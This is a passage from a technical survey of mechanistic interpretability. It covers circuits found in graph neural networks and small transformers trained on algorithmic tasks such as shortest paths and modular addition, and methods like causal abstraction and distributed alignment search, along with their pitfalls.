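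The delay resembles grokking, in which a network fits its training data early and starts to generalise much later. Here, though, the network generalised early and its circuit shrank later. Earlier work on other tasks had found that regularisation removes "vestigial" circuits, which memorise examples or use rules that don't generalise. He and colleagues argue that the extra edges in their network were instead a necessary part of the working circuit. The final 10 weights failed at epoch 1,000, which supports this. Some of the 73 edges may have been unnecessary, though, because the search that found them adds whole paths.

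Circuit size therefore depends on when training stops as well as on the algorithm. A faithful circuit found in this network at epoch 1,000 would have been seven times larger than necessary. He et al. conclude that training with L1 regularisation after test performance has levelled off can make a network easier to compress.

### Choosing the smaller of two numbers

In an earlier version of the experiment, the graphs had no edges from nodes to themselves. The minimum then covers only a node's neighbours, and U has to compare the best route through a neighbour, x, with the node's own old distance, y. The network learned to do this with one ReLU:

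min(x, y) = x − ReLU(x − y)

In the first step on the four-node graph, the best route to a has x = 2, and a's old value is y = 1,000, so the ReLU outputs 0 and the result is 2. At the source, x is 1,002 (through a, which hasn't been reached yet) and y is 0, so the ReLU outputs 1,002 and the source keeps its distance of 0.

The weights that He and colleagues read off implement the formula approximately. One neuron computes the correction as 0.962 × ReLU(0.5905x − 0.6102y), and a later layer rescales and subtracts it. Because the coefficients differ, the correction starts only when x is about 3% larger than y. By this calculation, the network accepts a route through a neighbour that is up to about 3% longer than the node's current one. This hardly matters in the first step, because y is either 0 or the stand-in for infinity.

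The circuit has 17 edges and a test loss of 0.0599, compared with 0.0642 for the full network. It took much longer to reach its final size. At epoch 10,000 MINAR still found 20 edges, and the final circuit did not generalise until around epoch 18,000. The connections that training removed between those epochs had helped to compute the same minimum.

### Reading reachability off the distance

He and colleagues then trained a network to compute both shortest distances and whether a node can be reached from the source in two steps. The textbook method for the second task is breadth-first search, which marks the source, then its neighbours, then their neighbours, and ignores edge weights. The network received an extra input marking the source and had a second output for reachability. It classified every node in the test graphs correctly.

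The circuit had 11 edges out of 18,432 and was nearly identical to the one for distances alone. It computes reachability as

r = −0.2927·x + 2.6463

where x is the neuron that holds the distance, and a positive r means "reachable". The circuit does not run a separate breadth-first search. He and colleagues call this a shortcut, and found functionally identical circuits from four other initialisations.

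Using distances for this purpose is sound in principle, because a node is reachable exactly when its distance is finite. But the threshold, where r reaches zero, is too low. It is at x = 2.6463 / 0.2927 ≈ 9.04, while unreachable nodes have a distance of about 1,000. A threshold just below 1,000 would be right for every graph whose edge weights add up to less than that.

If x equals the distance, the formula implies that the circuit should fail when edge weights are large enough, a prediction He and colleagues did not test. In the four-node graph, t has distance 5, so r = 1.18 and the answer is "reachable". Doubling all the edge weights raises the distance to 10 and lowers r to −0.28, so the answer becomes "unreachable", although t is still two steps from the source. The same failure should occur for any node within two steps whose shortest route is longer than 9.04.

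The distance at which the circuit fails depends on the scale of x, because the network multiplies x by another weight to produce its distance output. If x is half the distance, the circuit should fail beyond 18.08. The longest distance in the theorem's training graphs is 4 + 5 = 9, for which the formula gives r = 0.01 if x equals the distance. A classifier trained on that node would normally leave a wider margin, so x may well be smaller than the distance. At any scale, though, long enough edges should break the rule.

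The test graphs were much larger than the training graphs but apparently had no reachable nodes far enough away to expose the error. Their size may have helped hide it, since large, dense graphs have many two-step routes, which shorten distances. The full network might fail at a different point than the circuit. It classified 100% of nodes correctly and the circuit 98.3%, so the weights outside the circuit must affect some of the answers.

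The formula also explains why accuracy fell to 81.98% when He and colleagues removed the circuit. With the distance neuron at 0, r is 2.65 at every node, so the network calls every node reachable, which gives that accuracy.

### Seven tasks in one network

The largest experiment used seven graph tasks from SALSA-CLRS, a version of the CLRS benchmark for sparse graphs. Each task has its own input and output layers, but all seven share a two-layer graph network that runs repeatedly. The circuit search covers this shared network, which has 99,712 edges. Training used graphs of 4 to 16 nodes. The accuracies below are percentages.

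| Task | 16 nodes | 80 nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | 99.9 | 98.3 |
| Depth-first search | 70.7 | 36.4 |
| Dijkstra's shortest paths | 93.4 | 81.5 |
| Prim's minimum spanning tree | 81.2 | 48.2 |
| Bellman-Ford | 93.8 | 82.6 |
| Articulation points | 94.6 | 97.4 |
| Bridges | 78.7 | 88.2 |

(Depth-first search follows one branch as far as it can before backing up. An articulation point is a node, and a bridge an edge, whose removal disconnects the graph.)

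Faithfulness measures how closely a circuit matches the network, not how accurate the network is. A faithful circuit for depth-first search here therefore explains a network that gets nearly a third of its answers wrong, even on graphs of the size it trained on.

He and colleagues scored the circuits with two fidelity measures that count changed predictions. These come from work on explaining a graph network's predictions by pointing to parts of the input graph. With the definitions in Amara, Ying and colleagues (2022), *GraphFramEx*, adapted to circuits, they are

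Fid⁺ = 1 − (share of predictions that stay the same without the circuit)

Fid⁻ = 1 − (share of predictions that the circuit alone reproduces)

A necessary circuit has a Fid⁺ near 1, and a sufficient one has a Fid⁻ near 0. The characterisation score is the harmonic mean of Fid⁺ and 1 − Fid⁻, so it is low if either of these two terms is low.

He and colleagues' printed equation has "not equal" where *GraphFramEx* has "equal", which reverses both Fid⁺ and Fid⁻. Suppose removing a circuit changes 12 of 16 predictions, and the circuit alone reproduces 14. Then Fid⁺ is 0.75, Fid⁻ is 0.125 and the characterisation score is 0.81. Under the printed equation, the values would be 0.25, 0.875 and 0.17, so a good circuit would look bad. In their plot captions, He and colleagues interpret a higher Fid⁺ as a more necessary circuit and a lower Fid⁻ as a more sufficient one, which agrees with *GraphFramEx*,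 so the equation is almost certainly a misprint.

Even with the right definitions, Fid⁺ depends on how common each answer is. With the circuit removed, the two-task network could no longer judge reachability and always answered "reachable", but this changed only the 18% of its answers that had been "unreachable". Fid⁺ would therefore be about 0.18, and the characterisation score about 0.30, even though the network needs the circuit to judge reachability. The necessity formula given earlier avoids this problem by dividing by the effect of ablating everything. *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (2023) describes another fault in Fid⁺ when it is used for its original purpose, evaluating explanations. On one dataset, Fid⁺ was highest for explanations that lacked half of the correct edges.

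To find the circuits, He and colleagues set all input features to zero in the corrupted graphs and ran MINAR with K up to 3,000. On most tasks, EAP, EAP-IG (EAP with averaged gradients) and the plain weight gradient all gave higher characterisation scores than ranking edges by weight size. To their surprise, the weight gradient often beat both EAP and EAP-IG.

The formulas may explain this. The gradient with respect to the weight from neuron i to neuron j is zᵢ · ∇ⱼL, where ∇ⱼL is now the gradient with respect to j's input. EAP replaces zᵢ with z′ᵢ − zᵢ. If the corrupted activation z′ᵢ is close to 0, as it may be when all the input features are 0, the two scores differ mainly in sign, which the absolute value removes. Neither formula includes the weight itself, although a connection with a weight of 0 transmits nothing. The two methods gave different circuits in the shortest-path network,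 where the corrupted inputs included values of 1,000.

Zeroing the features also fits some tasks better than others. Whether a node is an articulation point depends only on the graph's structure, and the clean and corrupted graphs have the same structure, so they have the same correct answer. The only input that changes is a number marking each node's position in the node ordering. The resulting circuit shows how the network responds to these numbers, and that response may be a small part of how it finds articulation points. He and colleagues suggest changing the graph's structure for such tasks.

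They also compared the circuits for different tasks at K = 500, where each contains less than 1% of the edges. They measured overlap as the total absolute weight of the edges two circuits share, divided by the total for all edges in either. Dijkstra's algorithm, Prim's algorithm and Bellman-Ford had strongly overlapping circuits, and so did depth-first search, articulation points and bridges. The first three use edge weights, and the standard methods for articulation points and bridges rely on depth-first search. EAP and EAP-IG showed the overlap among the weight-based tasks more strongly, while the weight gradient detected the overlap among the depth-first tasks at smaller K.

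He and colleagues suggest that shared circuits may explain why training on related tasks together can help, as when Veličković and colleagues found that learning reachability improved a network's shortest-path results. The overlap is consistent with that, but part of it may come from the way the circuit search was set up. The three weight-based tasks share the same kinds of input, the same corruption and the same form of output, a predecessor for each node. Their circuits would share the edges that carry edge weights into the network even if the later computation differed. Removing the shared edges and checking whether all three tasks fail while the other tasks still work would be a more direct test.

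## Circuits in transformers trained on algorithms

He and colleagues knew how many weights to look for in their shortest-path network because a proof gave the number. Researchers who study transformers have usually had no such proof and have had to infer the algorithm from weights and activations. The founding example is modular addition, adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number P. On a clock face, P is 12, so 8 + 6 = 2.

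### Addition on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained small transformers to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 113 × 113 possible pairs. The networks soon got every training pair right but reached near-perfect accuracy on the other pairs only after about 10,000 epochs, an example of grokking. Nanda and colleagues then worked out by hand what a one-layer network had learned.

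The network places each number on a circle. For a frequency k, it represents a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/P, and does the same for b. The attention and feed-forward blocks then compute

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)

and the output weights give each candidate answer c a logit proportional to cos(w(a+b−c)), which peaks when c is the right remainder. On the clock face with k = 1, the numbers 8 and 6 sit at 240° and 180°. The angles add up to 420°, the same position as 60°, where 2 is.

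On a single frequency, some wrong answers score almost as high as the right one, so the network adds up waves at five frequencies, k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. An answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998 on frequency 14, compared with 1 for the right answer. With all five waves weighted equally, it scores about 1.4, compared with 5 for the right answer.

To test this account, Nanda and colleagues wrote the logits as a sum of waves in a and b and deleted everything except the waves at the five frequencies, which lowered the loss by 70%. Deleting any one of these frequencies raised it significantly. In the feed-forward block, the algorithm needs ten directions in activation space, a sine and a cosine for each frequency. Keeping only those directions halved the loss, and removing them raised it from 0.00000024 to 5.27, higher than the 4.73 from guessing evenly among the 113 answers. The ten directions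 are therefore sufficient and necessary, although they are not a subgraph of heads and neurons.

These ablations also showed how the mechanism developed during training. The network came to rely on the five frequencies between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, while its accuracy on new pairs was still poor. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, then removed what the network had memorised, and accuracy on new pairs jumped.

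### Clocks and pizzas

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, showed that this "clock" algorithm is only one of the ways a transformer can learn modular addition. They trained two one-layer networks to add modulo 59, one with ordinary attention and one that gave every token the same fixed attention weight. Both were perfectly accurate and arranged the numbers on circles, but the network with fixed attention used a different algorithm, called the "pizza".

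Fixed attention can add the vectors for a and b but can't multiply them, as the clock requires. The pizza works with the midpoint between the two numbers. On the clock face, the midpoint of 8 and 6 lies at 210°. The midpoint of 1 and 1, which also add up to 2, lies at 30°, on the same line through the centre. Each answer has its own line, so the network has to find which pair of opposite slices contains the midpoint. This takes only absolute values, and two ReLUs can compute one. The resulting logits are

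clock: cos(w(a+b−c))

pizza: |cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c))

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. For 8 and 6 it is 0.87, but for opposite numbers such as 1 and 7 it is 0, so a single pizza can't compute the sum for such pairs. The network compensates by using several pizzas with different frequencies, because pairs that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

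The formulas predict differences that Zhong and colleagues could measure. A pizza uses only the sum of the embeddings of a and b, so its output has the same gradient with respect to both embeddings. In a clock, the gradient with respect to a's embedding depends on b. The logit for the right answer depends on a − b in a pizza but not in a clock.

| Measure | Fixed attention | Ordinary attention |
|---|---|---|
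| Similarity of the gradients for a and b | 99.4% | 33.4% |
| Independence of the right answer's logit from a − b (0 to 1) | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with only the three main circles | 91.4% | 100% |

When only one circle of the network with fixed attention was kept, the pizza formula explained 99.2% of the variance in the network's logits and the clock formula explained 75.4%.

Zhong and colleagues also trained many networks with attention strengths between the two extremes. Networks with stronger attention tended to learn the clock, and the switch from pizza to clock came at a higher attention strength in wider networks. Some networks learned neither algorithm. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that solved the task arranged the numbers on clean circles, compared with 6% to 12% of transformers with two to four layers. Others placed the numbers along lines or more complicated curves,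 and they left those algorithms for future study.

If circuits were made of whole blocks, the Clock and Pizza networks would have the same circuit, in which the token encoding feeds the attention block, which feeds the feed-forward block, which feeds the output. Faithfulness and necessity tests on those blocks couldn't distinguish the two algorithms.

### What later work has added

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the clock and the pizza implement the same, more abstract algorithm. They model it on the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. For example, several numbers below 91 leave 3 when divided by 7, and several leave 10 when divided by 13, but only 10 does both.

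They argue that each frequency in a trained network supplies an approximate set of this kind. On the circle for frequency 14 with P = 113, answers that differ by 8 are neighbours, so a neuron that is active for one answer is also active for answers 8 or 16 away. Only the other frequencies separate these answers. The number of frequencies needed grows with the logarithm of P. By their theorem, with P = 113, six random frequencies give the right answer a lead of at least 0.6, out of a maximum score of 6, with 90% probability.

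McCracken and colleagues found first-layer neurons of the predicted form in feed-forward networks and in both kinds of transformer, with one to four layers. This supports a shared template, but the template leaves out how the network combines a and b, which is where the clock and pizza algorithms differ. Whether two networks run "the same algorithm" therefore depends on how detailed the description is. They conjecture that the template extends to other groups, including permutation groups, where earlier studies disagreed about what networks learn.

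The choice of basis also matters for modular multiplication. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) reported that networks trained to multiply use all frequencies about equally, which suggested a less interpretable algorithm than the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this result to using the wrong Fourier transform. If we write each nonzero number as a power of a fixed base, multiplying them amounts to adding their exponents. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 4 is 3⁴, so 2 × 4 is 3⁶, which equals 1. With a transform that orders the numbers by their exponents, the network's representation again uses only a few frequencies, and its neurons fall into clear groups.

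*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the trigonometric mechanism in an image generator trained on pictures of the numbers, so the mechanism is not limited to transformers that output a number.

In *Learning Modular Exponentiation with Transformers*, Africa, Kapoor and Sorg (2025) patched the decoder's self-attention heads one at a time in a network trained on modular exponentiation. For inputs where the power is smaller than the modulus, the heads of the last layer, a quarter of those tested, were enough to match the full network's accuracy. This locates a circuit for plain exponentiation but doesn't show how those heads compute a power.

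### Climbing a tree

Results on path-finding are more varied. For *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer* (2024), Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues trained a six-layer transformer with one attention head per layer on trees of 16 nodes. The input lists the tree's edges in random order, then a goal node and the root, and the network outputs the path from the root to the goal. It gave the correct path for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

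The network works backwards from the goal node, up the tree. In the first layer, attention copies each edge's parent onto the token for its child, so that one position holds the whole edge. The same layer copies the goal node to the last position. In each later layer, the head attends to the edge whose child is the node it has reached and copies that edge's parent to the last position. Each of these layers moves one level up the tree, for five levels in total. Working upwards avoids having to choose between children at each fork, since each node has only one parent.

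Brinkmann and colleagues used causal scrubbing to test their hypothesis about how the transformer finds paths through trees. This method replaces an activation with its value on another input where, under the hypothesis, it should hold the same information. For example, they hypothesised that the head in layer 3 writes the node two edges above the goal, so they replaced its output with its output on a different tree that has the same node in that position. These swaps preserved close to 100% of the network's performance on paths of up to five steps. On longer paths, the hypotheses about the heads in the last two layers failed the test.

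For those longer paths, the network also climbs from other nodes in parallel. It stores the resulting pieces of path at positions whose tokens it no longer needs, such as commas, and joins them to the main path near the end. A probe could read the pieces from these positions with an F1 score of 92.8%. Replacing the activations there with activations from other trees had no effect on paths of up to four steps and very little on five-step paths, but it significantly hurt performance on longer ones.

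The last two layers also raise the logits of the current node's children that have children of their own. This heuristic often gives a good guess when the goal is far away, since a node without children can't lead to it.

Brinkmann and colleagues analyzed the network only on edge lists ordered from the leaves up to the root, although it had been trained on shuffled lists. They report that other orders seem to produce similar mechanisms with small variations.

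### Merging reachable sets

Saparov, Kim and He (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, used directed graphs without cycles, in which a node can have several parents. Given the edges, a start node and a goal node, the network must name the next node on a path from the start to the goal. The difficulty depends on the lookahead, which is the number of steps the network must search to tell the right branch from the others.

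Performance depended heavily on the training graphs. Ordinary random graphs almost always have a lookahead of 1 or 2, and a six-layer network trained on 883 million of them did badly even at a lookahead of 5. Another network, trained on graphs with lookaheads spread evenly from 1 to 20, was nearly perfect on every kind of test graph.

Saparov and colleagues hypothesised that this network stores a set of reachable nodes at every node and merges the sets in each layer. In a chain of nodes numbered 1 to 9, node 1 would hold {1, 2} and node 2 would hold {2, 3} after the first layer. The second layer would merge these sets at node 1 to give {1, 2, 3}. Node 1 would then copy {3, 4, 5} from node 3 in the third layer and {5, 6, 7, 8, 9} from node 5 in the fourth. The distance covered doubles with each layer, from 1 step to 2, 4 and 8, so six layers could cover 32 steps, compared with only five or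 six if each layer added one step.

To find out whether the network does this, they developed a method that reconstructs its computation for one input at a time.

1. Run the network on the input and record all activations, attention weights and logits.
2. In the last layer, take each attention weight from the final token, set it to 0 and recompute the logit of the network's answer. Then raise the weight to the largest value in its row, rescale the row and recompute again. If either change lowers the logit by more than 0.4, mark the weight as important. Raising weights matters because some heads attend to every token except one, and the exception carries the information. If no weight passes, mark those with the largest effect.
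3. Make the same two changes to every weight in the earlier layers. Mark a weight as important if changing it shifts an important last-layer weight by more than a set amount, or lowers the answer's logit by more than 0.4.
4. Explain each important weight. Replace one node's name throughout the input with an unused name, or set the encoding of one position to zero, and recompute the query or the key with the earlier attention patterns frozen. If the dot product of query and key changes by more than a threshold, the weight depends on that name or position.
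5. Build the computation graph from the first layer up. At the start, each token holds only its own name and position. Accept an important weight if both of its tokens already hold the information it depends on, and then credit the receiving token with all of that information. Finally, delete every accepted weight that has no route to the output.

A six-layer network has 98,304 attention weights for an input of 128 tokens. The method tests them for every input, so it suits only small networks.

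Saparov and colleagues applied the method to 2,000 held-out inputs, 100 for each lookahead from 1 to 20. They sorted the accepted attention operations into merges of reachable sets and copies from nodes reachable from the start or the goal, and discarded the rest. An input counted as explained if an unbroken chain of merges carried every node on the path from its own token to the final token. The algorithm explained almost all inputs in the trained networks, but the method did not find it in a network with random weights.

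### What could have counted against the hypothesis

The five steps don't assume any particular algorithm, which is a strength of the method. The researchers use the hypothesis only when they sort the operations, and after that only a missing chain of merges can count against it. The trained networks could have failed this test, so the result is informative. But the analysis discards operations of unexpected kinds, so they can't count against the hypothesis. If merges made up five of an input's hundred important operations, the input would still count as explained.

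The untrained network is a weak control for the same reason. Because it can't solve the task, it shows only that chains of merges don't appear by chance, not that the method would reject a network that solves the task in another way. A network that used backward chaining might pass, since each step up a tree adds one edge to a stored path, which resembles a merge with a very small set. The trained network's accuracy helps rule this out, because six layers of one-step chaining couldn't handle a lookahead of 20.

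A faithfulness test would be to ablate the discarded operations, leaving only the merges and copies, and check whether the network still finds the next node. Another useful control would be a network known to search in a different way, such as one compiled from a program. Saparov and colleagues acknowledge that the network may simultaneously use other algorithms or heuristics on some inputs.

They also measured the share of maximal merges, which combine the largest sets available at that layer, and found that it was well below 100%. In the chain example, node 1 would make a non-maximal merge if it copied {2, 3, 4} from node 2 in the third layer instead of {3, 4, 5} from node 3, and would then reach only three steps ahead.

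They use this to explain why a network trained on lookaheads of up to 12 also handled 13 and 14, but nothing longer. If all its merges had been maximal, its sets would have reached 16 steps by the fifth layer and 32 by the sixth. But training never required more than 12 steps, so the network had spare layers and no pressure to use them efficiently. The explanation fits, though the network evidently could merge wastefully and still succeed at every lookahead it trained on. Comparing the sets the network builds at lookaheads 14 and 15 would test the explanation more directly.

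### Measuring distance between edges

In *Spectral Journey*, Cohen, Gromov and colleagues (2025) found a third algorithm. They trained two-layer transformers to output shortest paths on unweighted, undirected graphs with 3 to 10 nodes. The networks reached 99.42% accuracy, while one-layer networks couldn't learn the task.

The explanation uses the line graph, which has one node for every edge of the original graph and joins two nodes if their edges share an endpoint. The line graph of the four-node example is the ring s–a, a–t, b–t, s–b. Spectral embedding, a standard technique, uses the eigenvectors of a matrix built from a graph to give its nodes coordinates, so that well-connected nodes are close together. Here it puts the four edges at the corners of a square. If each corner is 1 from the centre, edges that share an endpoint are about 1.4 apart and opposite edges are 2 apart.

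To go from s to t, one can leave s along the edge that is closest to any edge at t. Both s–a and s–b are 1.4 from an edge at t, so the method treats them as equally good first steps, which is correct because both routes have two edges. Cohen and colleagues found that the networks' representations of edges after the first layer correlate strongly with these coordinates, and that some heads in the second layer attend to the edges at the current node and at the target. They then wrote the procedure as an ordinary program, which scored 99.32%.

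The close match in accuracy is limited evidence that the network runs the spectral procedure, because breadth-first search is always right on these graphs and would also score within a percentage point of the network. Comparing errors would be a better test, since a network running the spectral procedure should fail on the same graphs as the procedure. The correlation is also indirect evidence, since any representation that places distant edges far apart would resemble the spectral one to some extent. Intervening on the edge representations, as Brinkmann and colleagues did with the heads in their network, would provide stronger evidence.

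### Why the algorithms differ

| | Brinkmann and colleagues | Saparov and colleagues | Cohen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphs | Trees, 16 nodes | Directed, no cycles, up to 41 nodes | Undirected, 3 to 10 nodes |
| Output | Whole path | Next node | Whole path |
| Layers | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| Tokens can attend to | Earlier tokens | All tokens | Earlier tokens |
| Algorithm | Climb from the goal | Merge reachable sets | Compare distances between edges |
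| Main evidence | Swapped activations | Perturbed attention weights | Correlations and attention patterns |

The shape of the graphs probably matters. In a tree, each node has one parent, so a network climbing from the goal only has to store one path. When nodes can have several parents, it has to store a set of nodes.

Depth is another likely factor. Six layers are enough to climb most paths in a 16-node tree one step at a time, but not to search 20 steps ahead. With two layers, even doubling covers only two steps, so training favors estimating distances if the network has to handle paths of up to nine edges.

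The input format may also affect which algorithm a transformer learns. If tokens can attend only to earlier ones, the tokens for an edge near the start of the list can't receive information from edges listed after it. This makes it hard to build a reachable set at every node, and may explain why the tree network assembles its paths at the end of the input. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) proves that a one-layer transformer can learn the tree task if it writes out the path from the goal to the root as an intermediate step and then reverses it.

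These explanations remain guesses because the three studies differ in several ways at once. They also used different methods, each suited to detecting a particular kind of mechanism, so some of the differences in their findings may come from the analysis. For instance, the tree network joins stored paths, which is close to merging sets.

### How training graphs select the algorithm

In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained transformers to predict which pairs of nodes in a graph are connected by a path. The input is the graph's adjacency matrix, which has a 1 wherever two nodes share an edge and along the diagonal. A two-layer transformer trained on random 20-node graphs was almost perfect on new random graphs, but its accuracy fell to nearly zero on graphs made of two separate chains or two separate groups of fully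 connected nodes.

The network that failed had enough layers for the task. In a simplified transformer, each attention layer multiplies three copies of its input together, so the first layer can compute A³, which is positive for all pairs of nodes within three steps of each other. The second can compute A⁹, and L layers can reach 3^L steps. Ye and colleagues prove that such a network can reach no further if its weights are not negative, and networks trained without that restriction stopped at the same distance. Two layers can therefore reach nine steps, the length of a ten-node chain.

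The same layers can also learn a heuristic that multiplies the two nodes' degrees (the number of edges each has) and predicts that the nodes are connected if the product is high. This often works on random graphs, but in a graph made of two separate groups of ten fully connected nodes, every node has the same degree, so the heuristic can't distinguish pairs in the same group from pairs in different groups.

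The training graphs determine whether the model relies on matrix powers or the heuristic. If a pair of nodes is connected but too far apart for the matrix powers to reach, only the heuristic can raise its score, so training on such pairs strengthens the heuristic. Disconnected graphs weaken it, because it wrongly joins their parts. When most training graphs are within reach of the matrix powers, the model learns to rely on matrix powers instead of the heuristic.

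Ye and colleagues trained one-layer networks, which can connect nodes up to three steps apart, on random eight-node graphs. They limited the graphs' diameter (the longest shortest path between connected nodes) and tested the networks on pairs of separate chains of two reported lengths. Networks trained on graphs with diameters of up to 2 learned the shorter chains but failed on the longer ones. With diameters of up to 3, they did well on both lengths, and with diameters of up to 4, they struggled on both.

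The remedy also worked in standard transformers. When Ye and colleagues retrained the two-layer network only on 20-node graphs with diameters of up to 9, it generalised to the two chains. In the simplified networks, the remedy still worked when a small share of the training graphs exceeded the networks' capacity.

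## Testing whether a network holds an algorithm's variables

Circuit discovery starts from the network and works towards a description of what it does. Researchers can also start from a candidate algorithm, predict what would happen if one of its variables took a different value, and check whether the network responds the same way to a matching intervention. An algorithm that passes this test for all its variables is a causal abstraction of the network, meaning a simpler description that gives the same answers as the network both in normal runs and after matching interventions.

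*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) treats both the algorithm and the network as causal models, meaning sets of variables with a rule for computing each one from the others. In Bellman-Ford on the four-node graph, the variables are the edge weights and the distances d(a), d(b) and d(t). An intervention replaces a variable's rule with a fixed value. To compare the two models, a researcher matches each variable of the algorithm to a part of the network, then checks whether fixing the variable and fixing the matching part have the same effect.

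### Swapping one variable between runs

An interchange intervention uses activation patching to test whether a network holds one of the algorithm's variables. The researcher takes the activations thought to hold that variable from the run on one input (the source), patches them into the run on another (the base), and compares the network's output with the algorithm's output after the same swap.

The base input is the original four-node graph, where d(a) is 2 and the answer is 5. In the source input, the weight of s–a is 1, so d(a) is 1. If we copy the activations thought to hold d(a) from the source run into the base run, the output should be exactly min(1 + 3, 4 + 2) = 4 according to the algorithm. Ordinary activation patching tests only whether the output changes. An output of 4.5 would show that the activations affect the output, but not that they hold d(a).

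The test is stricter when the source differs from the base in other ways too. Suppose the source has s–a at 1 and a–t at 5. If the activations hold d(a), which is still 1, the output should still be 4. But if they hold the length of the whole route through a, their source value is 1 + 5 = 6, and the output should be min(6, 6) = 6. If a–t were 3 in both graphs, both hypotheses would predict 4.

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps, over many pairs of base and source, for which the network's output matches the algorithm's prediction. If s–b has length 1 in the base graph, the route through b has length 3, and the answer is 3 whatever d(a) is. On such pairs, swapping a neuron that the network never uses would score 100%. IIA is informative only if the algorithm predicts a changed answer for a good share of the swaps.

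### Variables spread over many neurons

The simplest way to match an algorithm to a network is to assign each of the algorithm's variables its own group of neurons. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with hierarchical equality, the task of deciding whether two pairs of items both match or both differ. A natural algorithm computes one variable for each pair (same or different) and compares them. In a network they built by hand, two neurons compute ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁), which are equal only when x₁ = x₂, so together they hold the first variable. Earlier work had found no such groups of neurons in a network trained on the task, but rotating the activation space of a hidden layer revealed the variables.

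A small example shows why rotation helps. Suppose one neuron holds n₁ = d(a) + d(b) and another holds n₂ = d(a) − d(b). The base has d(a) = 2 and d(b) = 4, and the source has d(a) = 1 and d(b) = 7.

| Copied from the source | n₁, n₂ after the swap | d(a), d(b) they encode | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6, −2 | 2, 4 | 5 |
| n₁ | 8, −2 | 3, 5 | 6 |
| n₂ | 6, −6 | 0, 6 | 3 |
| Component along the direction (1, 1) | 5, −3 | 1, 4 | 4 |

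Neither neuron holds d(a), but the direction (1, 1) does, and swapping along it gives the predicted answer of 4.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for such directions automatically. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, give the swap in a form that amounts to

h′ = h(base) + Rᵀ( R·h(source) − R·h(base) )

where h is the vector of activations and the k rows of R are perpendicular directions of length 1. The formula removes the base's component along those directions and puts in the source's. Gradient descent adjusts R until the outputs after the swaps match the algorithm's predictions, while the network's own weights stay fixed. The researcher then measures IIA on new pairs. The researcher also chooses k, although a variant called Boundless DAS learns it. The function that converts activations into the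 new coordinates is the alignment map. It has to be invertible so that the changed coordinates can be converted back into activations.

In the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, DAS did best at locating variables. Features from sparse autoencoders, which learn without labels to represent activations using many rarely active features, did no better than neurons.

Pîslar and colleagues used DAS to follow a sum through GPT-2 small, which they had fine-tuned to add three numbers X, Y and Z from 1 to 10. They could locate each number separately up to layer 4, but only the total at layer 11. In between, X + Y scored higher than the other partial sums, probably because each token can attend only to earlier ones, but it never fitted perfectly. However, IIA can be perfect for a variable that the network has not computed yet. The total had an IIA of 100% at every layer, including those where the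 network had not yet added anything, because copying enough information about the source's three numbers produces the source's total.

### Directions the network doesn't use

DAS searches for directions that make the test succeed, so a success may not reflect what the network does on its own. Makelov and colleagues described an illusion of this kind in 2023. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) explains it in terms of two directions, one that varies with the variable but has no effect on the output, and another that affects the output but does not vary with the variable. A direction between the two can pass the test even though neither passes it alone.

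In the four-node example, suppose the activation u holds a copy of d(a) that no later layer reads, and the activation v is 0 for every input. The later layers get d(a) by another path and add 2v to it, which normally has no effect. We swap the component along the diagonal between u and v, using a source input where d(a) is 1. The pair (u, v) changes from (2, 0) to (1.5, −0.5), and the network computes min(2 − 1 + 3, 6) = 4, as predicted. The same happens with any other source, so IIA is 100%. Swapping u alone or v alone would not change the output.

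Makelov and colleagues considered such results unfaithful because they exploit directions that don't affect later layers. Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that a genuine representation may partly lie in such directions. If the network wrote d(a) along the diagonal and later layers read only v, the same swap would be a correct intervention. The two cases differ in whether v varies with d(a) in ordinary runs. In the illusion v is always 0, so recording v on a range of inputs would expose the problem.

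### When the alignment map does the computing

A more general objection concerns the alignment map itself. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map can be any invertible function, any algorithm that solves a task can be aligned perfectly with any network, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as strings of text can.
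- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, some set of activations would produce each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to match the algorithm's variables, with at least one to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

The second and third assumptions matter most. A network could run Bellman-Ford backwards from t, so that its intermediate state is (3, 2) and it never computes d(a). Its activations still identify the input graph, so a complicated enough map can compute d(a) = 2 from them, store it in one coordinate, and keep the rest of the information about the graph in the others. When we replace the 2 with a 1, the inverse map can compute that the answer should be 4 and return activations that the rest of the network turns into 4. The swap succeeds because the map, rather than the network, does the forward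 computation. Geiger and colleagues discuss an older version of this problem in philosophy, where Putnam and Searle argued that loose definitions of "implementing a computation" are trivial to satisfy.

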